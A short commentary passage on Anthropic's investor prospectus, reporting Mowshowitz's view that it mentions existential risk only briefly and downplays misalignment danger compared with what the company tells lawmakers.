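Anthropic's prospectus is a useful check on the theory that warnings of catastrophe make an AI company more valuable. If they did, Anthropic had reason to stress them to investors. But Mowshowitz thought Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated misalignment mostly as an ordinary business problem, and was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". He has long worried about such risks and may have wanted more emphasis than most readers would. If he is right, though, Anthropic gave investors a calmer account of the danger than it gave lawmakers.
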